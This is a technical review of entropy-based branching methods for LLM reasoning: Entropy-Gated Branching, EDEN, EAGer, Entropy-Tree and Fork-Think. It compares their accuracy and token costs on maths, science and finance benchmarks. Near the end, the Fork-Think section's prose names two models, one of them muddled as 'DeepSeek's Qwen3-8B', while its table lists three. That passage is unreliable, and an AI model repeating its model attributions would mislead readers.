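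On arithmetic questions close to the training data, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B tracked accuracy (a correlation of 0.99, against 0.84 with consistency). On medical topics absent from training, it tracked consistency more closely (0.94, against 0.81 with accuracy) and badly overestimated accuracy on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below chance (25%), although accuracy on many questions was lower than that. When Yax and colleagues tested arithmetic-trained models on science or medicine, confidence also switched from tracking accuracy to tracking consistency.

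This is discouraging for a gate, because consistency is just entropy rescaled and inverted. On unfamiliar problems, a trained confidence score would mostly repeat what the raw probabilities already show. The models in the study were small and answered without written reasoning, so a model that works through a problem first might do better. Otherwise, catching a confident error requires information from outside the model's distribution, such as a failed program test or a contradicting document.

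## Entropy-Gated Branching: extra search scored by a second model

A second model that judges reasoning can supply some of that outside information. Li, Callanan and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning*, use token entropy to decide where a search should branch and a process reward model to decide which branches to keep. (The similarly named Entropy-Guided Branching, which Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching*, responds to uncertainty about which software tool to call.)

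### From uniform to gated search

The method modifies beam search, a standard procedure that develops several partial solutions in parallel. In the version guided by a process reward model, the search keeps *K* partial solutions, and the generator writes *W* alternative next steps for each, where a step is roughly a line or a paragraph. The process reward model scores all *K* × *W* candidates, and the best *K* go on to the next round. This version generates and scores the same number of candidates at every step, even when the generator assigns such high probability to one continuation that all *W* come out nearly identical.

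Entropy-Gated Branching, or EGB, spends that effort selectively. Each round goes as follows:

1. The generator writes the next step of every partial solution, while the software computes the entropy at each token.
2. If the entropy never exceeds a threshold τ, that solution contributes one candidate.
3. If it does, the software returns to the first token over the threshold, deletes everything from there on, and has the generator write *W* continuations from that point.
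4. The software removes candidates that are identical token for token.
5. The process reward model scores the rest, and the *K* best go on.

If *U* of the *K* partial solutions are uncertain, a round produces at most

$$K + (W-1)U$$

candidates. With four partial solutions and four continuations each, uniform search produces 16 per round. EGB produces 7 if one solution is uncertain, 4 if none is, and the full 16 if all are. The formula leaves out the deleted tokens and the work of scoring. The pseudocode in the appendix also differs from this description: it checks entropy once per step and has no rollback.

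Li and colleagues calculate entropy with base-2 logarithms, so their thresholds are in bits, and one bit is 0.69 nats. A threshold of 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, equals the entropy of an even choice among four tokens. It is almost exactly the value Cao and colleagues start with in their training method. The choice between "add" and "subtract" in the train problem has an entropy of 1.12 bits, so it would not trigger extra search at this threshold.

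The process reward model offers some protection against confident errors, which never trigger branching. A good scorer will drop a partial solution that contains such an error, but only if another partial solution avoids it.

### Do entropy spikes mark flawed steps?

Li and colleagues justify the gate by reporting that 39 of 50 entropy spikes (78%) led to a flawed reasoning step, but they give no comparable figure for steps without a spike. That figure could be high, because their example uses Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on a financial exam question, and a model that weak may make flawed steps very often. A spike would be an excellent warning if only 20% of the other steps were flawed, but almost useless if 70% were.

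The count also doesn't show how many flawed steps began without a spike. Ko and colleagues' results suggest there could be many, since nearly half of the damaging tokens they found in Qwen3-8B's traces were predicted with near certainty.

### Accuracy against a single pass and against beam search

Li and colleagues tested six open models on MATH-500, GSM8K, the 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, and mock exams for two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification. They ran the Qwen3 models with extended reasoning switched off, and set *K* and *W* to 4. The scorer was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers for a single pass, beam search with the same scorer, and EGB, in that order.

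| Generator | CFA Level I | CFA Level II | AIME | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.8 / 58.7 / 61.5 | 39.8 / 50.6 / 51.7 | 6.7 / 10.0 / 11.1 | 70.4 / 73.8 / 77.4 | 76.8 / 86.6 / 89.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.3 / 72.7 / 69.7 | 54.5 / 52.3 / 60.8 | 17.8 / 21.1 / 18.6 | 82.8 / 81.2 / 83.8 | 90.9 / 93.2 / 94.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5 / 76.0 / 77.7 | 51.7 / 57.4 / 61.4 | 18.9 / 18.9 / 22.2 | 82.4 / 82.4 / 84.2 | 92.7 / 94.5 / 95.5 |
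| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.4 / 43.8 / 42.3 | 25.6 / 31.8 / 34.1 | 2.2 / 3.3 / 3.3 | 21.8 / 45.8 / 44.2 | 36.4 / 63.0 / 61.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.2 / 51.1 / 52.3 | 36.4 / 38.6 / 42.6 | 5.6 / 10.0 / 11.1 | 39.0 / 55.8 / 56.8 | 72.3 / 87.5 / 84.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2 / 56.9 / 55.8 | 38.1 / 43.8 / 51.1 | 4.4 / 11.1 / 11.1 | 41.8 / 60.2 / 62.2 | 83.1 / 91.4 / 90.7 |

The headline gains are relative improvements over a single pass. The abstract reports an average improvement of 22.6%, but the results section reports 18.4%. Averaged over all 30 cells, accuracy rises from 46.8% to 55.4%, a gain of 8.6 percentage points, or 18.4% of the starting figure. Absolute and relative gains can differ greatly for individual models. Llama-3.2-1B doubles its score on MATH-500, a gain of 22.4 points, while Qwen3-8B gains 1.8 points, or 2%.

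Beam search with the same scorer averages 54.1%, so scored search accounts for 7.3 of the 8.6 points and the gate adds the other 1.3. A majority vote over 16 solutions, with no scorer, averages 52.5%. EGB beats beam search in 20 of the 30 cells and ties in two. Beam search wins the other eight: CFA Level I, MATH-500 and GSM8K with Llama-3.2-1B; CFA Level I and AIME with Qwen3-4B; CFA Level I and GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B; and GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B.

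More than two thirds of the gate's advantage over beam search comes from CFA Level II. EGB leads by an average of 4.5 points there, compared with 1.6 on MATH-500, 0.5 on AIME and essentially nothing on the other two. Most of the Level II scores are multiples of 1/176, so the exam probably has 176 questions, and 4.5 points is about eight of them. The biggest lead, 8.5 points for Qwen3-4B, may be partly a misprint. Another table gives beam search's score as 58.27% instead of 52.27%, which would reduce the lead to 2.5 points.

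### How much the scorer contributes

Scored search helps the weakest generators most. Averaged over the five benchmarks, beam search scores 14.3 points higher than a single pass with Llama-3.2-1B, but only 2.0 points higher with Qwen3-8B. This is consistent with the scorer, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, contributing knowledge that a smaller generator lacks.

Hardware that can run that scorer could instead run Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a generator of the same size and family. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) measured its accuracy on GSM8K at 96.6% with a majority vote over eight solutions. Llama-3.2-1B with EGB gets 61.9% on the same benchmark.

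Cinquin and colleagues paired this generator with the same scorer on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The simplest way to use the scorer is best-of-N, which generates *N* complete solutions and returns the one with the highest score. With eight solutions, it reached 72.7% accuracy, against 71.4% for a majority vote. Beam search generated about two and a half times as many tokens but reached only 71.8% to 71.9%. At least one of the eight solutions was right on 79.8% of problems, so the scorer often failed to pick an available correct solution. Its scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. They were also less reliable on problems unlike those in GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the scorer's training data.

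EGB relies on the scorer throughout a solution, including the early steps, where the scorer is weakest. Li and colleagues do not compare EGB with best-of-N using the same scorer; their baseline chooses among 16 complete solutions by vote. It is therefore unclear whether branching mid-solution achieves anything that scoring finished solutions would not.

More candidates can even do harm when the scorer is noisy, as Joo and Klabjan (2026) show in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. Suppose only one candidate can still lead to the right answer, and its true score is two standard deviations of the scorer's noise above those of its rivals. It ranks first 92% of the time against one rival, 82% against three and 59% against fifteen, because each added rival is another chance for noise to produce a higher score. Keeping several candidates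 per round reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

This suggests another explanation for the CFA Level II results. The scorer was trained on mathematics problems, and on this finance exam scored beam search does worse than majority voting for four of the six generators. When the gate seldom triggers branching, a poor scorer has fewer chances to pick the wrong candidate. EGB may therefore do better partly because it branches less, regardless of where it branches.

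Li and colleagues repeated some of the tests with a different scorer, built on Llama-3.1-8B. With Qwen3-1.7B, EGB led beam search by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 2.6 under the original scorer. With Llama-3.2-1B, EGB went from trailing by 0.5 points to leading by 1.7. So the gate's benefit doesn't depend on one scorer. But the choice of scorer can matter more than the gate, since the switch lowered beam search's result with Llama-3.2-1B from 46.1% to 42.8%.

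### Thresholds and the missing random gate

Li and colleagues also varied the threshold on two benchmarks. These are averages over the six generators:

| Threshold (bits) | MATH-500 | CFA Level II |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (beam search) | 66.5 | 45.7 |
| 0.5 | 60.9 | 45.7 |
| 1.0 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| 1.5 | 66.1 | 48.2 |
| 2.0 | 66.8 | 48.5 |
| 2.5 | 68.1 | 48.8 |
| 3.0 | 67.3 | 48.4 |
| 4.0 | 66.2 | 49.5 |
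| No branching (majority vote) | 64.7 | 47.4 |

The Entropy-Gated Branching (EGB) paper concludes that there is a broad safe zone in which moving the threshold by 0.5 or 1 bit typically changes accuracy by 1 to 3 points. That is fair for the middle of the range. At 2.5 bits, EGB beats beam search in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.3 points on average. But a threshold of 0.5 bits cuts Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 82.4% to 69.0%, and with Llama-3.2-1B, EGB does worse than beam search on MATH-500 at every threshold tried.

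Li and colleagues describe these as validation scores, meaning scores on questions set aside for tuning. But in all 12 cases, the scores at threshold 0 match the beam search test scores in the main table to two decimal places. If they tuned the threshold on the test questions, the main results overstate EGB's performance.

The appendix varies *K*, *W*, the scorer, the threshold and the reasoning mode, but it doesn't include a control that branches at random positions at the same rate. The last row of the table can't serve as that control, because it removes the branches and also replaces the scorer with a vote. On CFA Level II, the best average comes at a threshold of 4 bits, the entropy of an even choice among 16 tokens, so branching must be rare. Branching just as rarely at random positions might do just as well.

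The tests of *K* and *W* give some further reason to doubt that uncertain tokens are the decisive branching points. Keeping more partial solutions raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 36.2% to 48.8%, but increasing the number of continuations at each uncertain token from 2 to 16 added only 1 to 2 points for the larger models. One might expect a larger gain from the added continuations if those tokens were decisive.

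### Speed and extended reasoning

The case for EGB is stronger on speed. On H100 chips it ran 31% to 75% faster than beam search, depending on the benchmark. EGB produces fewer candidates, so there is less to generate and score. With a small generator, scoring takes more computation than generating, because a 7-billion-parameter scorer needs about seven times as much arithmetic per token as a 1-billion-parameter generator.

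Li and colleagues did not time majority voting, giving its lower accuracy as the reason. They did compare the methods at equal nominal budgets, counting complete solutions for voting and *K* × *W* for the search methods. At a budget of 32, EGB reached 85.7%, which was 3.0 points above beam search and 6.5 above voting. This budget excludes the scorer's computation, and that omission favours both search methods over voting. It also includes branches that EGB never opened, so the comparison with beam search, if anything, understates EGB's advantage.

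Extended reasoning raised scores more than any of these searches. On CFA Level II, it raised Qwen3-8B's single-pass score from 51.7% to 68.8%, compared with 61.4% for EGB without it. It typically made the models two to five times slower. Adding EGB to extended reasoning raised scores by another 4.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.8 for Qwen3-4B, and almost nothing for Qwen3-1.7B. For Qwen3-8B, the combination took about 280 seconds per question on average, compared with 60 for EGB without extended reasoning. Most current models reason at length before they answer, so these smaller gains better indicate what EGB could add today.

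### Adjusting the number of branches

A gate can vary the number of branches instead of just turning branching on or off. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this without using token entropy. The method samples several next steps and measures how much they differ in meaning. When they are similar, it keeps the best two and writes two continuations of each instead of four.

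Huang and colleagues found that most continuations from the same point were near-duplicates, with a similarity above 0.95 on a scale where identical texts score 1. In scored beam search with Llama-3.1-8B, their rule cut the time per GSM8K problem from 49.6 to 29.5 seconds, while accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.0%. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.0%. Search can evidently save time by dropping many branches, with little loss of accuracy. They concede that their theoretical argument may fail where a tiny difference between two steps, such as one digit or a minus sign, changes the final answer. Writing "add" instead of "subtract" is another such difference.

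Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, let the number of branches grow with entropy. At each token their method, EDEN, tries the $B_t$ most probable continuations:

$$B_t = \max\left(1, \left\lfloor B_{\max} \cdot \frac{H_t}{\ln V} \right\rfloor\right)$$

The brackets mean rounding down, *V* is the size of the vocabulary, and $B_{\max}$ is 5 in the main experiments. EDEN doesn't need a process reward model because it ranks partial solutions by the probability the generator assigns them, adjusted for length.

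Dividing by ln *V* makes the rule very conservative. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a second branch opens only when entropy reaches 4.8 nats, the entropy of an even choice among about 118 tokens. The train problem, at 0.78 nats, would get a single branch. Evans and colleagues also allow entropy to be calculated over only the 20 most probable tokens, which lowers the threshold to 1.2 nats, but the train problem would still get a single branch.

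Evans and colleagues prove a guarantee for adaptive branching. If step *t* receives $m_t$ units of computation, they bound its chance of error by $A_t e^{-\kappa_t m_t}$. Here $A_t$ grows with entropy, because more tokens are plausible, and $\kappa_t$ shrinks with it, because the candidates are harder to tell apart. For a fixed total budget, the sum of these bounds is smallest when

$$m_t = \frac{1}{\kappa_t}\ln\frac{A_t\kappa_t}{\lambda}$$

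with λ chosen to use up the budget. This allocation beats an equal split whenever the steps differ in entropy in the way the assumptions require.

Evans and colleagues add that the best allocation always gives more to steps with higher entropy, but that holds only if the budget is large enough. For example, if an easy step with *A* = 2 and κ = 1 shares two units of computation with a hard step with *A* = 4 and κ = 0.1, the best split gives 1.6 units to the easy step, because extra computation barely helps the hard one. The guarantee also concerns finding more probable text. The proof defines an "error" as failing to pick the most probable continuation, and even that continuation may lead to a wrong answer.

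In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-3B generated solutions of up to 400 tokens. SciBench is a set of college-level science problems. An expansion is one call to the generator for the next token.

| Benchmark | Greedy | Vote of 5 | Beam search, width 3 | EDEN | EDEN's expansions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.5 | 78.7 | 81.5 | 80.5 | 598 |
| MATH-500 | 27.4 | 30.8 | 29.2 | 32.8 | 840 |
| HumanEval | 27.0 | 19.6 | 28.8 | 31.3 | 965 |
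| SciBench | 4.9 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 1,018 |

EDEN is clearly better than greedy decoding on GSM8K. Its 95% intervals overlap with beam search's on all four benchmarks, and beam search scores higher on GSM8K. Evans and colleagues report 1,200 expansions for beam search on every benchmark. This is exactly three times the 400-token limit, so it looks like a maximum rather than a measured average. Short GSM8K solutions would need fewer, so EDEN's true saving in expansions may be smaller than the table shows. Evans and colleagues also caution that expansions are not the same as running time, because uneven branching is harder to process in parallel on a GPU.

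A small further test added scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to EDEN's ranking. Accuracy on 50 MATH-500 problems rose from 32% to 36%, a gain of two problems.

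## EAGer: following both of the two most likely tokens

Without a process reward model to prune weak branches, a search has to limit how many it opens. *EAGER* (Entropy-Aware Generation; Scalena, Zotos and colleagues, 2025) uses token entropy to do this. It begins each problem with one trace, splits it where entropy is high, and runs every resulting trace to its end.

### How a trace splits

At each position, the software takes the 20 most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and computes the entropy of this shortened list:

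$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{20} p_j}, \qquad H^{(20)} = -\sum_{i=1}^{20} q_i \ln q_i$$

If the result reaches a threshold θ and fewer than 32 traces are in progress, the trace splits into two copies, one continuing with the most likely token and the other with the second most likely. Each copy can split again later. Otherwise, the model samples its next token as usual. The software stops checking entropy once 1,000 tokens have passed since the last split, so it can miss a high-entropy token that follows a long stretch of low-entropy text.

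In a log that Scalena and colleagues published with their code, a model had just written "number of total possibilities, by considering". The entropy was 2.56, above the threshold of 2.5. One trace continued with "sym", presumably the start of "symmetry", and the other with "favorable".

Both copies reuse the text before the split. Two 10,000-token traces that split at token 6,000 require generating 14,000 tokens instead of 20,000. In general, two traces of length *L* that split at token *s* require 2*L* − *s* tokens, so an early split saves little. The method also saves tokens on easy problems. If the gate never triggers a split, it generates one trace where ordinary sampling would generate 32.

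Models differ in which saving matters more. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B averaged 18 traces per problem and used 53% fewer tokens than 32 independent traces, mostly because there were fewer traces. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 30 traces and still used only half the tokens, so nearly all of its saving probably came from shared text. (Scalena and colleagues label their token counts in hundreds of thousands, but that would mean under 1,800 tokens per trace for Qwen3-4B on AIME. Millions fit better, at about 17,700. The percentages are the same either way.)

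### A gate for many options that follows only two

Scalena and colleagues tested thresholds from 1.8 to 2.7. An even choice between two tokens, at 0.69 nats, can never reach them. Even six equally likely tokens give only 1.79, and it takes thirteen to reach 2.5. The scale ends at ln 20, or 3.00. (These figures assume natural logarithms. In bits, a two-way tie scores 1 and still falls short.)

The entropy threshold is therefore poorly suited to two-way branching. In the train problem, following both "subtract" and "add" would be ideal because the second most likely token is the right one, but EAGer doesn't branch because the entropy is only 0.78 nats. When EAGer does branch, many tokens are plausible, but it follows only two. At an entropy of 2.5 nats, the two most likely tokens can hold at most 49% of the rescaled probability, so neither trace follows the tokens that hold the rest. The EDEN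 rule of Evans and colleagues, applied to the same 20 tokens, would open four branches at that entropy.

The gate also misses some cases of diffuse uncertainty. The distribution with 0.50 on one token and 0.01 on each of fifty others has an entropy of only 1.40 nats after it is cut to 20 tokens and rescaled, which is below every threshold tested.

A small margin would be a more natural trigger than entropy for a two-way split. Scalena and colleagues test only entropy, but they propose trying other uncertainty measures in future work.

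### Entropy peaks and the choice of threshold

The evidence for the gate comes from an experiment with one model, Qwen3-4B, which generated 32 traces for each problem in five benchmarks. For each trace, Scalena and colleagues averaged the highest 0.1% of token entropies, about ten tokens in a 10,000-token trace. They found a correlation of about −0.55 between this average and the pass rate, the share of a problem's traces that end in the right answer.

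A correlation of that size accounts for about 30% of the variation in pass rate, so it is useful for telling hard problems from easy ones. But it doesn't locate the mistake within a trace or show that splitting at a peak works better than starting another trace from scratch. A system could use the same signal to decide how many independent traces to give each problem.

To set the threshold, Scalena and colleagues used 10 problems from MATH-500 for each model and kept the chosen value for all benchmarks. They then repeated the selection 30 times on Qwen3-4B, drawing the 10 problems from MATH-500, GSM8K or a set of logic puzzles. They got the same threshold in 27 of the 30 runs, which suggests that the calibration procedure is reliable, though they repeated it on only one model.

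EAGer is very sensitive to the threshold. With initial branching on AIME 2025, raising it from 2.0 to 2.3 reduced the number of traces Qwen3-4B generated per problem from 18.4 to 1.1, and the share of problems with at least one right answer fell from 77% to 60%.

### Three versions, one of which needs the answers

The procedure described so far is EAGer-init. The other two versions start from its output and spend some of the traces it saved. With a cap of *M* traces per problem and $n_i$ traces used on problem *i* out of *N*, the extra budget is

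$$b = \min\left(MN - \sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i,\; 2M\right)$$

EAGer-adapt gives extra traces to problems that reached the cap, on the assumption that there is more to explore when a trace keeps splitting. It doesn't require the correct answers.

The full version checks the traces against the answer key and gives extra attempts only to problems with no correct trace. If such a problem produced fewer traces than the cap allows, the software lowers the entropy threshold by 20%. If it reached the cap, the software raises the cap to as many as 96 traces. Scalena and colleagues intend this version for settings such as reinforcement learning, where the answers are available.

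The EAGer paper compares all three versions against 32 independent traces per problem. The benchmarks were AIME 2024 and 2025, HMMT 2025 (another school mathematics contest), GPQA Diamond, and HumanEval Plus (a version of HumanEval with more tests). The averages below are calculated from the paper's results, with SmolLM3-3B shown separately from the other three models (Qwen3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B and an 8B model from DeepSeek).

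| Method | SmolLM3-3B: pass@k | SmolLM3-3B: tokens | Other three: pass@k | Other three: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent traces | 37.0% | 100% | 82.9% | 100% |
| EAGer-init | 46.8% | 33% | 80.3% | 53% |
| EAGer-adapt | 60.8% | 47% | 83.5% | 60% |
| Full EAGer (answers known) | 68.0% | 43% | 84.6% | 51% |

For the three larger models, EAGer mainly saves tokens. Initial branching lowers pass@k by 2.6 points but saves nearly half the tokens, and EAGer-adapt matches independent sampling with 40% fewer tokens. These savings are worthwhile for anyone who needs at least one correct trace per problem.

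The full version's savings are harder to attribute to entropy. At its threshold of 2.5, Qwen3-4B averages a single trace per AIME 2025 problem in the first stage, so high entropy rarely triggers a branch. EAGer then uses the answer key to identify the solved problems and generates no more traces for them. Independent sampling could use the same key to stop at the first correct trace. Its pass@32 would remain 80%, or 24 of 30 problems. In the best case, it would need one trace for each of the 24 solved problems and 32 for each of the other six, for a total of 216 instead of 960. Scalena and colleagues don't report this baseline.

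The comparison also uses different values of *k*. Independent sampling always gets 32 attempts per problem, while the full version of EAGer can get more on problems it has not yet solved. These extra attempts can raise pass@k but not lower it.

### At least one right answer is not the right answer

All the accuracy figures in the table are pass@k, so a user without the answer key still has to find the correct trace. With independent sampling, the DeepSeek model produced at least one right answer on 95% of GPQA Diamond questions, but a majority vote was right on only 15%. GPQA questions have four options, and 32 random guesses would include the correct one 99.99% of the time, so a higher pass@k on this benchmark may only mean that the answers vary more.

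Majority-vote accuracy changed much less than pass@k. On AIME 2025, EAGer-init used at most half the tokens. It left Qwen3-4B's majority-vote accuracy at 70%, but lowered the DeepSeek model's from 67% to 60% (two problems) and GPT-OSS-20B's from 83% to 80% (one problem). The full version reached 73%, 70% and 83% on the same three models, but it used the correct answers to decide which problems got more votes. For EAGer-adapt, the version best suited to ordinary use, Scalena and colleagues report pass@k and some pass rates but no majority-vote accuracy.

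Voting over a tree can also give too much weight to traces that share an early choice. Suppose an early split produces two traces. The model is confident along one, which reaches the right answer, and uncertain along the other, which splits into ten. If most of those ten reach the same wrong answer, they outvote the right one, although they all depend on a single early choice. Independent traces don't multiply votes this way. A fairer count could weight each trace by the probability of the branch it came from.

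### The model behind the 37% gain

EAGer's headline improvement of up to 37% in pass@k comes from SmolLM3-3B on AIME 2025. Independent sampling solved 16 of the 30 problems at least once. The full version of EAGer, which requires the answer key, solved 22, a gain of 20 percentage points. EAGer-adapt solved 18 without the key, a relative improvement of about 12%.

The 37% appears next to a 59% saving in tokens in the conference abstract of *EAGer* (ICML 2026), but the two figures seem to come from different models. SmolLM3-3B used 46% fewer tokens in that comparison. The 59% saving fits Qwen3-4B, whose pass@k rose only from 80% to 83%.

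SmolLM3-3B also had an abnormally weak baseline. Its independent traces were right 6% of the time on AIME 2025 and 3% on GPQA Diamond, far below random guessing, and they solved no HumanEval Plus problems. Hugging Face, the model's developer, reports 36.7% on AIME 2025 and 41.7% on GPQA Diamond in *SmolLM3* (2025), and recommends the same sampling settings that Scalena and colleagues used.

Scalena and colleagues attribute the failure to repetition, with the model writing "The answer is:" over and over. The traces average about 29,000 tokens, close to the 32,000-token limit, which is consistent with many of them looping until the software cut them off.

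EAGer may break some of these loops by forcing one copy to take the second most likely token, but that can hardly explain the whole improvement. On HumanEval Plus, independent sampling failed in all 5,248 attempts. EAGer-init with a threshold of 2.5 generated only 2.6 traces per task, and its pass rate was 47%. One or two splits in otherwise ordinary sampling shouldn't make that much difference, so the two runs probably differed in some other way.

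A test at a higher temperature also suggests this. At a temperature of 0.9 instead of 0.6, SmolLM3-3B repeated itself 59% less often, and independent sampling solved 19 AIME 2025 problems at least once. Full EAGer also solved 19 at its chosen threshold of 2.5, even with the answer key, and between 16 and 21 at other thresholds. Its gain in pass@k therefore disappeared once the baseline improved, but it still used about a third fewer tokens.

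### Against other ways of saving tokens

In an appendix, Scalena and colleagues compare EAGer with two methods meant to reduce the compute needed for majority voting. Early-stopping self-consistency (ESC) samples traces in small batches and stops once all the answers in a batch agree. DeepConf, by Fu and colleagues, abandons traces whose confidence falls too low. Each cell below gives pass@k on AIME 2025, tokens in millions, and running time in hours.

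| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek 8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent traces | 80% / 17 / 12 | 80% / 22 / 27 | 90% / 10 / 29 |
| ESC | 80% / 11 / 25 | 80% / 13 / 40 | 90% / 7 / 30 |
| DeepConf | 80% / 15 / 10 | 80% / 19 / 24 | 93% / 7 / 20 |
| EAGer-init | 77% / 8 / 5 | 73% / 8 / 10 | 90% / 5 / 13.5 |
| EAGer-adapt | 80% / 12 / 8 | 77% / 13 / 15 | 95% / 5 / 13.5 |

EAGer-adapt uses fewer tokens than DeepConf with all three models. It uses clearly fewer tokens than ESC only with GPT-OSS-20B, but it runs two to three times faster because ESC has to wait for each batch. These running times are rough, since Scalena and colleagues did not isolate them from other loads on their machines.

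Some of the figures are uncertain. In the main results, EAGer-adapt uses 9 million tokens with both Qwen3-4B and the DeepSeek model, which would put it ahead of ESC. The 95% figure would mean solving 28.5 of 30 problems, which is impossible in a single run; the main results list 93%.

Pass@k is also an odd measure here because it measures whether at least one trace is correct, which neither ESC nor DeepConf aims to achieve. ESC stops when the answers agree because further traces are unlikely to change the vote, and DeepConf discards weak traces to improve the vote. Comparing majority-vote accuracy would be fairer to both.

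### Entropy-Tree

*Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also builds a tree of traces without a scorer, but it adds a test of whether the uncertain token matters. When entropy reaches its 80th percentile, the software takes the most likely token and checks the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. If the largest weight also reaches its 80th percentile, the trace splits among the top few tokens. The second condition should filter out words such as "the" and "it", where the model may only be undecided about grammar.

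This gate allows branching at far more tokens than EAGer's does. For Qwen3-8B, the 80th percentile of entropy was 0.672 nats, just low enough for an even two-way tie to pass. The models here belong to the older Qwen2.5 family, so their cut-off may differ. If the two conditions were independent, one token in 25 would pass both. A tree that split two ways at that rate would reach its cap of 20 traces after about 125 tokens. Most of each solution would then come after the last split, so the traces would share little text.

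Wei, Zhang and colleagues compared 20 traces from the tree with 20 independent ones, using Qwen2.5 models with 7B, 14B and 32B parameters on seven benchmarks. The tree had the higher pass@20 in 15 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in four and lost in two. Its average lead was 1.9 points. Its largest lead was with the 7B model on AIME 2025, where it solved 11 problems, compared with 7 for independent sampling. Its larger loss was 2.8 points, with the 14B model on MATH-500.

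The traces in a tree share their opening text, so the tree should need somewhat fewer tokens than 20 independent traces. But Wei, Zhang and colleagues don't report token counts or running times, so the size of the saving is unknown. They acknowledge that reading attention weights can slow generation. They also don't report majority-vote accuracy.

The paper measures whether disagreement among the 20 answers predicts an error. Its score is the probability that a wrong answer comes with more disagreement than a right one, so 0.5 is chance. The tree did better than independent sampling in eight of twelve comparisons, but usually by very little. It raised the score from 0.806 to 0.840 with the 7B model on MATH-500, but lowered it from 0.672 to 0.636 with the 32B model on the larger GPQA set.

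### Where an unscored tree should fork

Wei, Zhang and colleagues also tested splitting at random positions, a control that Li and colleagues left out of their work on Entropy-Gated Branching. With the 7B model on MATH-500, they split traces at random as often as the entropy gate would have, and pass@k was clearly lower. This is good evidence that choosing where to split by entropy works better than choosing at random, at least for this model and benchmark. When they raised the entropy cut-off from the 80th to the 90th percentile, results got worse. They suggest that the higher cut-off makes splits come too late, and that early splits are more useful.

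Beating random positions is a weak test, however. In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, Yu, Jang and Yu (2026) tested several other ways to place forks. They generated complete traces, then sampled new continuations from chosen points in each. On AIME 2025, with a 3B model, even trees with random forks were more likely than independent traces to find a right answer for the same number of tokens. A method like EAGer would therefore keep part of its advantage over independent sampling even if it chose where to branch at random.

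In a second test, they gave every placement rule the same budget and measured the share of problems solved at least once:

| Where the traces fork | Solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Random positions | 10.0% |
| Tokens with the highest entropy | 12.0% |
| Evenly spaced positions | 13.3% |
| Steps that receive the most attention | 14.7% |
| Starts of the sentences with the highest average entropy | 17.3% |

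Forking at regular intervals, which ignores the model's probabilities, did slightly better than forking at the highest-entropy tokens. Yu and colleagues found that high-entropy tokens cluster in short passages, so a search that picks the highest ones keeps resampling the same part of the solution. The text right after these forks varied more than under any other rule, but the variation stayed close to the fork. Averaging entropy over sentences spreads the forks out while still using the model's uncertainty.

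The scores are low and the gap between even spacing and token entropy is small, so their order could easily change with a stronger model. EAGer also has to decide whether to branch during generation, before it can compare a token with the rest of the trace. But clustering should affect it at least as much, since one uncertain passage can use up many of its 32 places and leave none for a later fork.

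Branches can also differ in wording but not in meaning. Evans, Ganesh and Ardon make this objection to token-level branching in general, including their own EDEN, in the abstract of their later paper, *SEMIE*. They propose sampling longer continuations and branching according to how much their meanings differ. This would avoid splitting between "so" and "thus", but would require generating several continuations before each decision.

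## Fork-Think: choosing one branching point after a trial run

EAGer branches during generation. Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-Think with Confidence*, put the decision off until there is a stretch of text to compare. Their method, Fork-Think, works as follows:

1. The model writes the first 2,048 tokens of a solution by greedy decoding.
2. The software scores each position, using the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens there.
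3. It picks the position with the lowest score and deletes everything from that token on.
4. The model samples 32 continuations from that point and finishes each one.
5. A majority vote picks the answer.

Fork-Think branches on every problem, easy or hard, and uses token probabilities only to choose where. It needs neither a process reward model nor a tuned threshold.

### Results against 32 independent traces

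The baseline samples 32 traces from the start of the problem and takes the same vote. Al-Khalili and colleagues ran both methods five times with DeepSeek's Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14B model. Each cell gives accuracy, then token count in millions.

| Benchmark and model | Independent traces | Fork-Think | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 80.1% / 20.2 | 81.8% / 14.2 | +1.7 |
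| AIME 2024, DeepSeek 8B | 86.0% / 22.6 | 86.0% / 20.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2024, Phi-4 14B | 77.8% / 12.2 | 77.0% / 11.2 | −0.8 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 75.4% / 22.0 | 75.6% / 15.9 | +0.2 |
| AIME 2025, DeepSeek 8B | 83.3% / 25.2 | 82.4% / 21.4 | −0.9 |
| AIME 2025, Phi-4 14B | 62.6% / 13.5 | 66.6% / 12.5 | +4.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-8B | 62.1% / 83.3 | 63.2% / 60.4 | +1.1 |
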